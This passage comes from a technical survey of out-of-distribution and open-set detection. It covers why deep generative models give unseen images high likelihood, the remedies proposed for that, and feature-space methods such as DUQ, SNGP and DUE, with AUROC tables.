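The guarantee therefore depends on the ratio $p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$. Meinke and Hein require every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every one in $p_{\text{in}}$. A narrower Gaussian falls faster, so the ratio tends to zero with distance, and the confidence tends to $1/K$ in every direction. This removes the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. For any chosen margin, the theorem also gives a distance beyond which the confidence is within that margin of $1/K$. Meinke and Hein use simple Gaussians because nobody can guarantee how deeper density models behave far from the data.

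That distance can be very large compared with the spread of the data. Suppose known images have 784 independent pixel values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unfamiliar images have the same mean and a standard deviation of 2. Known images lie about 28 units from the centre, but the density ratio stays above 1 out to 38 units. With ten classes, the formula's upper limit on confidence falls from practically 100 percent at 37 units to barely more than 10 percent at 39 units. A ball of radius 38 has about $10^{104}$ times the volume of one with radius 28, and the formula gives no useful protection for an unseen image anywhere inside the larger ball.

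The proof also covers whole neighbourhoods. Around each of 200 images of random noise, Meinke and Hein computed the largest region in which the corrected confidence cannot exceed 1.1 times $1/K$, or 11 percent with ten classes. They then searched these regions for images that each of several methods would score as more familiar than a typical known image. On all five datasets, the search succeeded every time against ordinary softmax and the Mahalanobis score, and never against the corrected classifier. Against ACET, a training method that lowers confidence on altered noise but offers no proof, the search failed in at least 96.5 percent of cases. Without a proof, such results depend on how good the search is. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein broke two published defences with better-adapted attacks in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*.

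None of the certified regions contained a training or test image. For real images of unseen classes, outlier exposure is the useful comparison. It trains an ordinary network to give equal probabilities on the same web images but adds no densities. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Known data | Unseen data | Softmax | Outlier exposure | Corrected classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
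| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

The corrected classifier beats softmax in each case but does slightly worse than outlier exposure, so the gain over softmax probably comes from the extra training images and not from the densities. The two CIFAR collections are labelled subsets of that web collection, which may make these tests easier than they look. The correction also gave 5.3 percent of the known CIFAR-10 test images a confidence below 11 percent, as if they were noise.

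Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, extended the certificates to more realistic inputs. They trained the network to have low confidence on an unfamiliar image and on every image within a fixed change per pixel of it, and computed an upper limit on its confidence across that whole region. Such a certificate covers small alterations of one photograph, so a different photograph of the same unseen animal would need its own certificate.

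## Generative models of the raw input: high likelihood for unseen data

The Gaussians that Meinke and Hein fitted to pixels are far too simple to describe photographs. Deep generative models describe photographs well enough to produce realistic new ones, so researchers hoped to reject unseen classes by setting a threshold on such a model's likelihood, meaning its density at the image. The idea goes back at least to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues tested it in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) and found that some unfamiliar images got higher likelihoods than the training data.

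### House numbers rated above the training photographs

Their main model was Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a vector of the same size. Training shapes $f$ so that the vectors follow a standard Gaussian density $p_z$. The log-likelihood of an image then has two parts:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_z(f(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

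The first part measures how probable the vector is under the Gaussian. The second, the volume term, corrects for how much $f$ stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

The table gives average likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Training data | New images from the same collection | Unfamiliar images |
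|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST, small pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model's density at a typical house number is therefore about $10^{994}$ times its density at a typical CIFAR-10 test photograph. The model also assigns house numbers higher density than its training photographs, which averaged 3.386 bits per value.

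The whole distribution of house-number scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause this. Nalisnick and colleagues got the same result with two other kinds of model: PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, and a variational autoencoder, which represents images with a compressed code. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference. However, a Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs than to house numbers.

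Glow assigned higher likelihood to house numbers than to photographs even when its volume term was the same for every image, so the volume term alone does not explain the result. It had seemed to be the cause because house numbers scored slightly worse than photographs on the Gaussian term and much better on the volume term.

### Narrow data inside broad data

The two collections have similar average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. Nalisnick and colleagues used an approximation around the shared average to show that the constant-volume Glow should assign higher likelihood to the less varied collection, whatever its weights. They confirmed one consequence, that fading images towards grey raises their likelihood. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

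Even a model that matches the density of the known inputs exactly can assign higher likelihood to unseen inputs. Suppose known inputs have 3,072 independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and unseen inputs differ only in that each feature has variance 0.8. Under this model, the log-density of unseen inputs is higher by 307 on average, while the standard deviation within each group is less than 40. A random known input would have a higher log-density than a random unseen one in fewer than one in a billion pairs, so the AUROC is practically zero.

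Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, start from a general formula for this gap, which they credit to Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. If $P$ is the distribution of known inputs, $Q$ that of unseen ones and $p_\theta$ the model, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\log p_\theta] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\log p_\theta] = D(Q\|p_\theta) - D(P\|p_\theta) + H(Q) - H(P)$$

The divergence $D$ measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and the entropy $H$ measures how spread out that distribution is. In the example, $D(P\|p_\theta)$ is zero because the model is perfect, and $D(Q\|p_\theta)$ is 36, which favours the known inputs. The entropy difference of $-343$ outweighs this, so the total is $-307$. Training can reduce only $D(P\|p_\theta)$, so it cannot remove the entropy difference.

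### High density in a tiny volume

A region can have very high density and still contain almost no samples if its volume is small enough. In a 1,000-dimensional standard Gaussian, nearly all samples lie at a distance close to $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ from the centre. The density at the centre is $e^{500}$ times higher than at that distance, but the volume near the centre is so small that samples almost never land there.

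*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that deep models behave in the same way. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers, despite assigning them such high likelihood. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) adds that simple images vary in few independent directions, so the model can assign high density around them and still give them little total probability. It proposes using two thresholds, one on likelihood and one on an estimate of the number of those directions.

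The 2019 remedy is a typicality test, which rejects inputs with unusually high likelihood as well as unusually low. It accepts an input if

$$\left|-\log p(x) - H\right| \le \epsilon$$

where $H$ is the model's entropy, estimated as the average of $-\log p$ over the training data. The test can also average $-\log p$ over a batch of inputs. In the 3,072-feature example it works well, because the unseen inputs' average score is nearly eight standard deviations from that of the known ones.

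The test still reduces each input to a single number. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, a vector whose every entry is exactly 1 has the typical length, 31.6, so it passes, though no random sample would look like it. Unseen images also pass whenever their likelihoods are ordinary for the known data. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) lists an AUROC of 71.4 percent for the typicality test with CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unseen data, but only 55.8 percent with CIFAR-100 as the unseen data. Larger batches make the test more sensitive, but a classifier usually has to decide about one image at a time, and a batch may mix known and unseen classes.

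### Backgrounds and complexity

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) looked at which pixels produce the high likelihoods. They trained a PixelCNN++ model on images of clothing and found that an image's likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black background pixels. Suppose each background pixel takes 0.1 bits to encode and each garment pixel takes 5. A shirt covering 400 of the 784 pixels then takes about 2,040 bits. A digit covering 150 pixels takes about 1,260 bits, and so has a higher likelihood, even if its pixels are harder to predict and take 8 bits each.

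Their repair trains a second model on images in which a fraction of the pixels, typically 10 to 20 percent, have been replaced at random. This destroys the shapes but preserves much of the background. The score is the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}$$

If both models predict the background equally well, its contribution cancels in the ratio. Using the ratio raised the AUROC from 8.9 to 99.4 percent for distinguishing clothing images from digits, and from 9.5 to 93.1 percent for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from house numbers.

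Ren and colleagues also built a test much closer to open-set recognition. The known classes were ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unseen classes were 60 groups discovered after 2016. Each input was a DNA sequence 250 letters long. The ratio raised the AUROC from 62.6 to 75.5 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for the top softmax probability and 69.5 percent for an average of 20 classifiers. Unseen bacteria that were genetically closer to the known ones were harder to detect. Ren and colleagues chose the method's settings using other bacteria, discovered between the two dates, so the method did need some examples of unknown classes.

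A file compressor can replace the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that the compressed size of an image predicts most of its likelihood. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was below $-0.9$ across a dozen image collections. They also took images of random noise and averaged ever larger blocks of pixels, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler. Their score subtracts the compressed size $L(x)$ from the model's own cost, both in bits per dimension:

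$$S(x) = -\log_2 p(x) - L(x)$$

A high score means that a general-purpose compressor encodes the image well compared with the trained model, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. The table gives AUROC in percent for models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Glow, likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, likelihood | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 2.4 | 100.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 |
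| House numbers | 8.3 | 95.0 | 8.3 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 58.2 | 73.6 | 52.6 | 53.5 |
| CIFAR-10 test images | 56.4 | 61.8 | 50.6 | 51.4 |

The correction fixes the paradox for simple images but helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose images are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. Even the 73.6 percent overstates how well the corrected score detects new classes. Serrà and colleagues compared each test collection with the training images, and in that comparison Glow's corrected score also marked new CIFAR-10 images as somewhat unfamiliar. Some of the apparent novelty of CIFAR-100 therefore comes from its images being new to the model, whatever their class.

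Kim and Yoon change the input instead of the score. Adding slight noise, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, to images of house numbers raised the AUROC to nearly 100 percent, because noise raises entropy. A deployed system has no labels for which images need noise, so their method extracts each image's features with a separate pretrained network, compares them with those of the training images, and adds more noise where the similarity is lower. The method performed about as well when the flow received only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the detector's information about the image comes from the similarity score, so the flow can't add evidence about novelty.

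### Flows learn how pixels fit together

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, attribute the model's failure to learn what a horse or a lorry looks like to the design of the flow's layers. Each layer leaves some pixels unchanged and uses them to transform the rest. The more accurately it can predict the transformed pixels from the unchanged ones, the higher the likelihood. In a common design the two groups alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the easiest way to predict a pixel is from its neighbours. A flow trained on images of clothing had learned to do this for any image with smooth patches, and it predicted the pixels of handwritten digits just as well.

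Splitting the image into top and bottom halves did not solve the problem, because the first layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer used it to reconstruct the top. Narrowing the networks inside the layers made both shortcuts harder to use. The narrowed flow assigned higher likelihood to clothing than to digits, but one trained on celebrity faces still assigned slightly higher likelihood to house numbers than to faces.

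The training objective doesn't determine the likelihood of unfamiliar images, because it depends only on the density at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density can match the first exactly on the training data and be arbitrarily high on the unfamiliar images. The density that training finds depends on the model's design. Flows can distinguish the unfamiliar images from the training images if they are trained to give the unfamiliar ones a low likelihood, but that requires examples of the unfamiliar data.

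A flow detects unseen data better when it is trained on features from a pretrained network instead of raw pixels, a method similar to fitting Gaussians to features. Kirichenko and colleagues used a network trained on ImageNet. The AUROC was close to 100 percent when the flow was trained on faces or house numbers, but only 73 percent when it was trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers were the unseen data. The pretrained network had learned from labels for a thousand kinds of object, so much of the improvement may come from that network.

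*Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) offers a simpler explanation, that the models fit the data badly, as a single Gaussian does when the data have a gap in the middle. Bad fit surely contributes, but the variance example shows that unseen data can get high likelihood without it.

### Why a perfect density is not enough

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that density is the wrong quantity, however well a model estimates it, because it depends on the coordinates used to describe the input. Under an invertible change of coordinates $f$, the density becomes

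$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

Suppose the brightness of a pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 everywhere. If the camera stores the square of the brightness instead, the density is 5 at an original brightness of 0.1 and 0.56 at 0.9. The pictures contain the same information, but a density threshold of 1 now accepts the dark pixels and rejects the bright ones.

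Under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can provably give every input any desired density. In two or more dimensions, it can even swap the densities of a normal input and an anomalous one without changing the overall distribution.

In one of their examples, which uses ordinary pixel values, about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are very dark. The white pixels share a single small cell of colour space, while the dark ones spread over a thousand cells of that size, so both have the same density. A threshold that rejects a rare dark grey with a tenth of that density therefore accepts the white pixels, even though a person would pick them out immediately.

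This problem doesn't affect class probabilities, because the determinant is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule. It also cancels in likelihood ratios, but they need a second density that describes the anomalies. Thresholding the density alone implicitly assumes that this second density is flat, and which density counts as flat depends on the camera's coordinates. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that to use a likelihood ratio, an engineer must first work out what the background is and then train a model of it.

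One counterargument is that if the distributions of known and unseen images don't overlap, a perfect density is zero on every unseen image in any coordinates, so all the failures come from imperfect models. Le Lan and Dinh discuss a paper that takes this view, and reply that even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap everywhere. The disagreement matters less in practice, because the deep density models in use spread some probability over the whole input space.

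### Rejecting by reconstruction error

Other methods test how well a model can reconstruct the input instead of using likelihood. An autoencoder compresses an image to a short code and reconstructs the image from that code. If it was trained only on known classes, it should reconstruct images from unseen classes badly.

Class-conditional versions connect this test to the label. *C2AE* (Oza and Patel, 2019) trains a decoder to reconstruct an image well when given the correct class label and badly when given a wrong one. At test time, the system tries every known label and rejects the image if the smallest error is too large. *Conditional Gaussian Distribution Learning for Open Set Recognition* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2020) also trains the codes of each class to follow a Gaussian, and uses both the density of the code and the reconstruction error to reject images. *Class-Specific Semantic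 Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) in effect replaces each prototype with a surface by giving each class its own autoencoder, which reconstructs a classifier's features instead of pixels.

Reconstruction error alone does not bound the accepted region. An autoencoder with only linear layers and a one-number code can reconstruct every point on a line, including points a million units from the data. Also requiring a minimum density for the code bounds the region, because an accepted input's code must then be near the codes of the known class.

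Diffusion models offer a more powerful version of the test. They learn to remove noise from images, so a detector can add noise to an input, denoise it with the model and measure the error. Javid and colleagues explain why this test can also give unseen inputs lower errors than known ones. Suppose known inputs are always $-1$ or $1$, equally often, and an unseen input is 0. With heavy noise (a standard deviation of 3), the noisy input carries little information about the original value, so the best denoiser outputs something near the known average, 0. The mean squared error is then about 0.90 for known inputs and 0.09 for the unseen one. With light noise (0.3), the errors are about 0.001 and 0.77, and the ranking is correct. In general, the error gap combines a mismatch term, which always raises the error on unseen inputs relative to known ones, with a term for how easy each kind of input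 is to denoise, which can lower it.

The paper's own detector, DUO, also measures how strongly the network's internal features react to small changes in the noisy image. EigenScore, an earlier method, estimates how much the plausible clean versions of a noisy image vary. The table gives AUROC in percent. None of these detectors uses class labels.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 known, house numbers unseen | CIFAR-10 known, CIFAR-100 unseen | CIFAR-100 known, CIFAR-10 unseen | Average of 12 pairs |
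|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion likelihood | 54.5 | 55.8 | 48.0 | 58.4 |
| Reconstruction error (DDPM-OOD) | 94.4 | 61.8 | 46.2 | 81.7 |
| EigenScore | 81.0 | 88.0 | 64.2 | 83.8 |
| DUO | 98.6 | 87.6 | 65.7 | 89.7 |

Reconstruction error detects the house-number images that likelihood failed to detect, but it does little to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. DUO does much better when CIFAR-10 is the known data, though it only matches the 87.3 percent that Meinke and Hein reported for an ordinary classifier's top softmax probability. When CIFAR-100 is the known data, DUO falls well short of their 78.6 percent. The networks differ, and their classifier was trained with labels, but an engineer doing open-set recognition has those labels too.

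Diffusion likelihood can work better on other kinds of data, such as molecules. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), it correctly ranked held-out protein families as less familiar in eight of nine datasets. It was still not reliable enough alone, but adding measurements of the path between molecular structure and noise improved detection significantly.

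### Diffusion classifiers

A diffusion model that takes a class label as input can also classify images. The system adds noise to an image, has the model remove it once for each label, and chooses the label with the smallest average error. This generative classifier still labels every image. If the average errors for "cat" and "dog" are 0.210 and 0.214, it chooses "cat", and it does the same if they are 0.510 and 0.514. To reject an image, it would need a limit on the error itself, which would have the problems just described.

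Recent claims about the robustness of these classifiers mostly concern covariate shift, where known classes appear in an unfamiliar style. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reports that they have significant advantages over discriminative models on realistic tests of this kind, but that diffusion versions need an impractical amount of computation. Other results are mixed. In *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), a diffusion classifier beat all but one of the discriminative models on sketches of ImageNet classes. Two other kinds of generative classifier did not show this advantage, so it probably comes from training on noisy images and not from modelling $p(x \mid y)$. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), adding snow and cartoon styles to images lowered a diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7 for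 an ordinary transformer and 5 for one pretrained without labels. None of these tests measures whether the classifier rejects unseen classes.

Likelihood training also does little to make a generative classifier learn the classes well. At 3.464 bits per dimension, Glow uses about 10,600 bits to encode a CIFAR-10 image, and knowing which of ten equally common classes the image belongs to can reduce this by at most 3.3 bits. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2020) that even a nearly optimal generative classifier cannot guarantee detection of inputs altered to cause misclassification. They could train robust models on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10.

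### Generating the unknown

A generative model can instead supply artificial examples of unseen classes. Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) did this in G-OpenMax, an extension of OpenMax. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones, on the known classes. They then generated images from mixtures of those classes and used these images to train an extra "unknown" output. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) applies a two-stage variant, IG-OpenMax, to radio signals from drones.

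The extra output lets the classifier reject inputs directly, but what it learns to reject depends on what the generator can produce. A mixture of a 4 and a 9 looks like a badly written digit, so it is a better example of an ambiguous input than of a novel one. Mixtures of known digits won't necessarily resemble the letter q. ARPL generated images by a different method, and they also helped little with unseen classes in a familiar style.

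## Where unseen inputs land in a learned feature space

Suppose a network receives two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its only feature is $x_1$. If a system accepts features between 0.5 and 1.5, its accepted region is bounded in feature space but is an infinite strip in input space, because $x_2$ can take any value. The inputs $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1000)$ have the same feature, so no threshold on a distance or density in feature space can separate them.

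Ordinary training can easily produce such a feature. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which both inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the label depends only on the sign of $x_1$, apart from occasional errors. The most accurate classifier therefore ignores $x_2$. Whether it should reject $(1, 1000)$ depends on what $x_2$ measures. An extreme value matters if $x_2$ is a medical reading, but probably not if it is the temperature on a distant planet. The training labels are not enough to distinguish these cases.

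Image networks discard far more of their input. For example, a widely used Wide ResNet reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. So around almost any image, there are at least 2,432 independent directions in which a tiny change has no first-order effect on the features. If pixel values can vary continuously, the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology implies that some image with at least one value at its minimum or maximum has exactly the same features as its photographic negative.

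Pixel values have a limited range, so the region of images a classifier accepts cannot be infinite, but it can include images very unlike the training data. The guarantees for prototypes, class densities and the Extreme Value Machine hold only in feature space. Jang and Kim likewise prove that their class scores decrease in certain directions of feature space, but they place no condition on the layers that compute the features. How many unseen inputs a system accepts depends on where the network maps them in feature space, which researchers have mostly studied by experiment.

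### Short feature vectors

Unseen inputs often get feature vectors close to zero. Dhamija and colleagues tested a two-feature digit network on Devanagari characters. The feature vectors had an average length of 94.9 for digits (standard deviation 27.5) and 32.3 for the characters (standard deviation 18.5). If both lengths were normally distributed, a minimum length that accepted 95 percent of the digits would also accept about 17 percent of the characters.

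*Spatial Location Constraint Prototype Loss for Open Set Recognition* compares how three networks, each trained on digits by a different method, respond to a photograph of a cat and to images of a 2 and an 8. In all three, the cat produced weaker activations in the last convolutional layer than either digit did.

Softmax hides much of this difference. Suppose a network without bias terms gives an image of a digit logits of 12, 4 and eight zeros. Shortening the image's feature vector to a third of its length lowers the top logit from 12 to 4, but the top probability falls only from nearly 1 to 0.82.

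Dhamija and colleagues widened the gap in length by training on examples of non-digits. Their Objectosphere loss favours equal class probabilities on these examples and adds a penalty on length:

$$\lambda \max(\xi - \|\varphi\|,\, 0)^2 \ \text{ for known inputs}, \qquad \lambda\,\|\varphi\|^2 \ \text{ for the examples of non-digits}$$

Here $\xi$ is the minimum feature vector length for a known input. When the logits have no constant terms, a feature vector of zero makes them all zero, so all classes are equally probable. After the network was trained with letters as the non-digits, its feature vectors had an average length of 76.8 for digits and 2.2 for Devanagari characters. With the threshold set to accept 1 percent of these characters, the network accepted and correctly labelled 96.6 percent of digits. A network with an extra "other" class, trained on the same letters, did so for 75.3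 percent.

The benefit was smaller on photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, half of CIFAR-100's broad categories as examples and the other half as unseen data, the corresponding figures were 36.0 and 34.3 percent. Multiplying the softmax probability by the feature length raised the first figure to 43.3 percent. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce short vectors, but not always, since most of the unfamiliar collections spread outwards in Xia and colleagues' plots of ARPL features.

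### The familiarity hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that the largest logit works as a familiarity score mainly because unseen objects lack familiar features, rather than because they have new ones. A logit is a weighted sum of features. Suppose the logit for "dog" adds up features for a muzzle, paws and fur, and a typical dog activates each at a strength of 2. The typical dog then gets a logit of 6, a cat that activates only the paws and fur features gets 4, and a sofa gets about 0. If the network has no feature for the sofa's cushions, they cannot change the logit.

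Unseen objects activated fewer features in a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes. Images of those six classes activated about ten features above a strength of 1, and images of the other four classes activated about six.

To check which features caused the lower logits, they trained a network on eight classes, including birds, boats and trains, and tested it on seven others, including cats and sofas. They also blurred the object in each known image and left the background sharp. If blurring changed a feature's activation, that feature must have depended at least partly on the object.

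They then compared the unseen image with the lowest top logit to the average known image of the predicted class. Features that respond to the object and count in favour of the class lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that are normally weak when the object is present, and count against the class when strong, lowered it by another 1.1. The other object-dependent features contributed about 0.2. Across all 857 unseen images, the first group accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score.

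This is good evidence about how the largest logit works. But if the network has no feature for a pattern, that pattern can't affect any logit, so part of the hypothesis is true by construction.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested three predictions. The first was that the largest logit would outperform Mahalanobis distance, which uses every feature whether or not it matters to the class. The largest logit did better in all five tests, with an AUROC of 88.3 percent against 59.7 on CIFAR-10, and 73.2 against 51.5 on the harder of two ImageNet tests. Müller and Hein later found that images with short feature vectors get Mahalanobis scores typical of familiar images. This may be another reason for the gap, since unseen images often have short vectors.

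Another prediction was that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more informative features. With ten known and ten unseen CIFAR-100 classes, adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised the AUROC from 75.7 to 88.6 percent, although the score still used only the ten known logits. Some features also became more specialised. In the ordinary network, every feature was active on at least 20 percent of known images, while the expanded network had five features active on 2 percent or fewer. However, training on the 80 classes also teaches the network to give the ten known classes low probability on other kinds of object, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of better features.

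Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that hiding part of a known object would make it look novel. When they blurred the known objects but not the novel ones, the AUROC fell from 67.1 to 54.0 percent, close to guessing. They expect a classifier to miss a novel object when a familiar one appears in the same picture, because the familiar one activates its usual features and keeps the top logit high. A system could reduce this problem by locating the objects and scoring each one separately. An attacker can also alter an input until its features match those of a known class, and such attacks can defeat OpenMax.

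*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) adds a weighted novelty score to the usual score for missing familiar features. The novelty score covers the parts of an image that the features fail to represent, which the method estimates using an explanation of the network's output.

Unseen classes that share most of their features with a known class remain difficult. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap", in which a classifier mistakes a new category for a similar known one with high confidence.

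### Feature collapse

Feature collapse occurs when a network maps clearly different inputs to nearly the same feature vector. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from both clusters landed on top of one of them.

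In some methods, the training objective directly encourages collapse. Deep kernel learning applies a Gaussian process to a network's features. A Gaussian process makes predictions by comparing an input with training examples, and its uncertainty grows as the input becomes less similar to them. Its training objective includes the penalty $\log\det(K + \sigma^2 I)$, where $K$ contains the similarities between training examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. For two examples with similarity $k$, the determinant is

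$$(1+\sigma^2)^2 - k^2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, this is 1.21 if the examples are completely dissimilar and 0.21 if they have identical features. Training can therefore lower the penalty by moving examples together, which may discard differences that would have distinguished an unseen input.

The 2020 paper by van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), a prototype method designed to prevent collapse. It gives each class $c$ a centroid $e_c$, which is a running average of that class's features, and the score

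$$K_c = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c\,\varphi(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the length of the centroid vector and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. The system rejects an input if every class's score is low. Training also includes a gradient penalty:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

The gradient measures how quickly the total score changes as the input changes. The penalty discourages both very large gradients, which make the score unstable, and very small ones, which suggest collapse. Penalizing only large gradients would not prevent collapse, because a function that gives every input the same score has a gradient of zero. In a test with two crescent-shaped classes, the one-sided penalty left areas of high certainty outside the data, while the two-sided penalty did not.

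The explanation of why the penalty works is incomplete, and van Amersfoort and colleagues call it speculative. The score is a single number, so its gradient points in one direction. For a CIFAR-10 image, the penalty therefore controls how the score changes in that direction but does not constrain the other 3,071.

With CIFAR-10 as the known data and house numbers as the unfamiliar data, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 86.1 to 92.7 percent and lowered its accuracy on known images from 94.2 to 93.2 percent. An ordinary softmax network of the same design had an AUROC of 90.6 percent, so centroids without the penalty did worse than softmax. With clothing as the known data and digits as the unfamiliar data, a weak penalty raised the AUROC from 94.8 to 95.5 percent, but a penalty ten times as strong lowered it to 93.2 percent.

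### Preserving distances

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, use a condition that would close the gap between feature space and input space. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$, it requires

$$L_1\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\|x-x'\|$$

with $0 < L_1 < 1 < L_2$. The upper limit prevents small changes to an input from causing large changes in its features. The lower limit prevents collapse. If a system accepts only inputs whose features lie within a distance $r$ of some training example's features, every accepted input must lie within $r/L_1$ of that example. The accepted region is then bounded in input space too.

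Their method, the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP), applies this idea to residual networks. Each block in these networks adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. If $g$ multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most $c$, and $c$ is below 1, the block multiplies that distance by between $1-c$ and $1+c$. Spectral normalization keeps $c$ low by scaling down a layer's weights when they could stretch distances too much. A Gaussian process then replaces the softmax layer's linear scores. With a single training example and no noise, its variance at feature distance $r$ from that example is $1-e^{-r^2}$, which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2.

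The factors multiply from block to block, so the lower limit weakens quickly. With $c = 0.9$, three blocks can shrink a distance to a thousandth of its original value, and the twelve blocks in SNGP's image network could shrink it to a trillionth. Under the guarantee, an accepted image could then be up to a trillion units from a training image for every unit of feature distance between them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two CIFAR-10 images can be at most about 55 units apart.

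In SNGP, a stricter limit can make it harder to separate unfamiliar inputs from the training data. *Monotone, Bi-Lipschitz, and Polyak-Lojasiewicz Networks* (2024) tested SNGP with three blocks on the two crescents. With $c = 0.1$, which lets distances change only by a factor between 0.73 and 1.33, SNGP did not completely separate the unfamiliar points from the training data. It did better with the looser limit of $c = 0.9$. A network with a different kind of layer separated the points under the stricter limit, so the failure came from how SNGP enforces the limit.

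A network cannot preserve distances between all images if it has fewer features than pixel values, since some different images must then share the same features. Liu and colleagues require it to do so only for realistic inputs, where a large reduction in dimensions can still preserve distances approximately. They also want the distance to reflect meaning, but spectral normalization controls ordinary distance between pixel values. A photograph of an unseen animal is probably about as far from the training photographs in pixels as a new photograph of a known animal is, so preserving those distances wouldn't separate the two.

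Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax output and uses the same residual connections and spectral normalization to prepare the features for a density model. As *probly* (2026) describes it, the method fits a Gaussian to each class's features after training. A low density marks an input as novel, and an even spread of softmax probabilities marks it as ambiguous. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* recommends DUQ and DDU for high-quality uncertainty estimates from a single network, whereas other methods average several networks or repeated samples.

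### Testing the constraint

Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) introduced deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), which combines a distance-preserving network with a different approximation to the Gaussian process. They compared it with earlier methods, using the same kind of Wide ResNet for every method. The table gives percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers as the unfamiliar data.

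| Method | Accuracy on known images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax network | 96.2 | 93.2 |
| DUQ | 94.9 | 94.0 |
| SNGP | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| DUE | 95.6 | 95.8 |
| Average of five ordinary networks | 96.6 | 96.7 |

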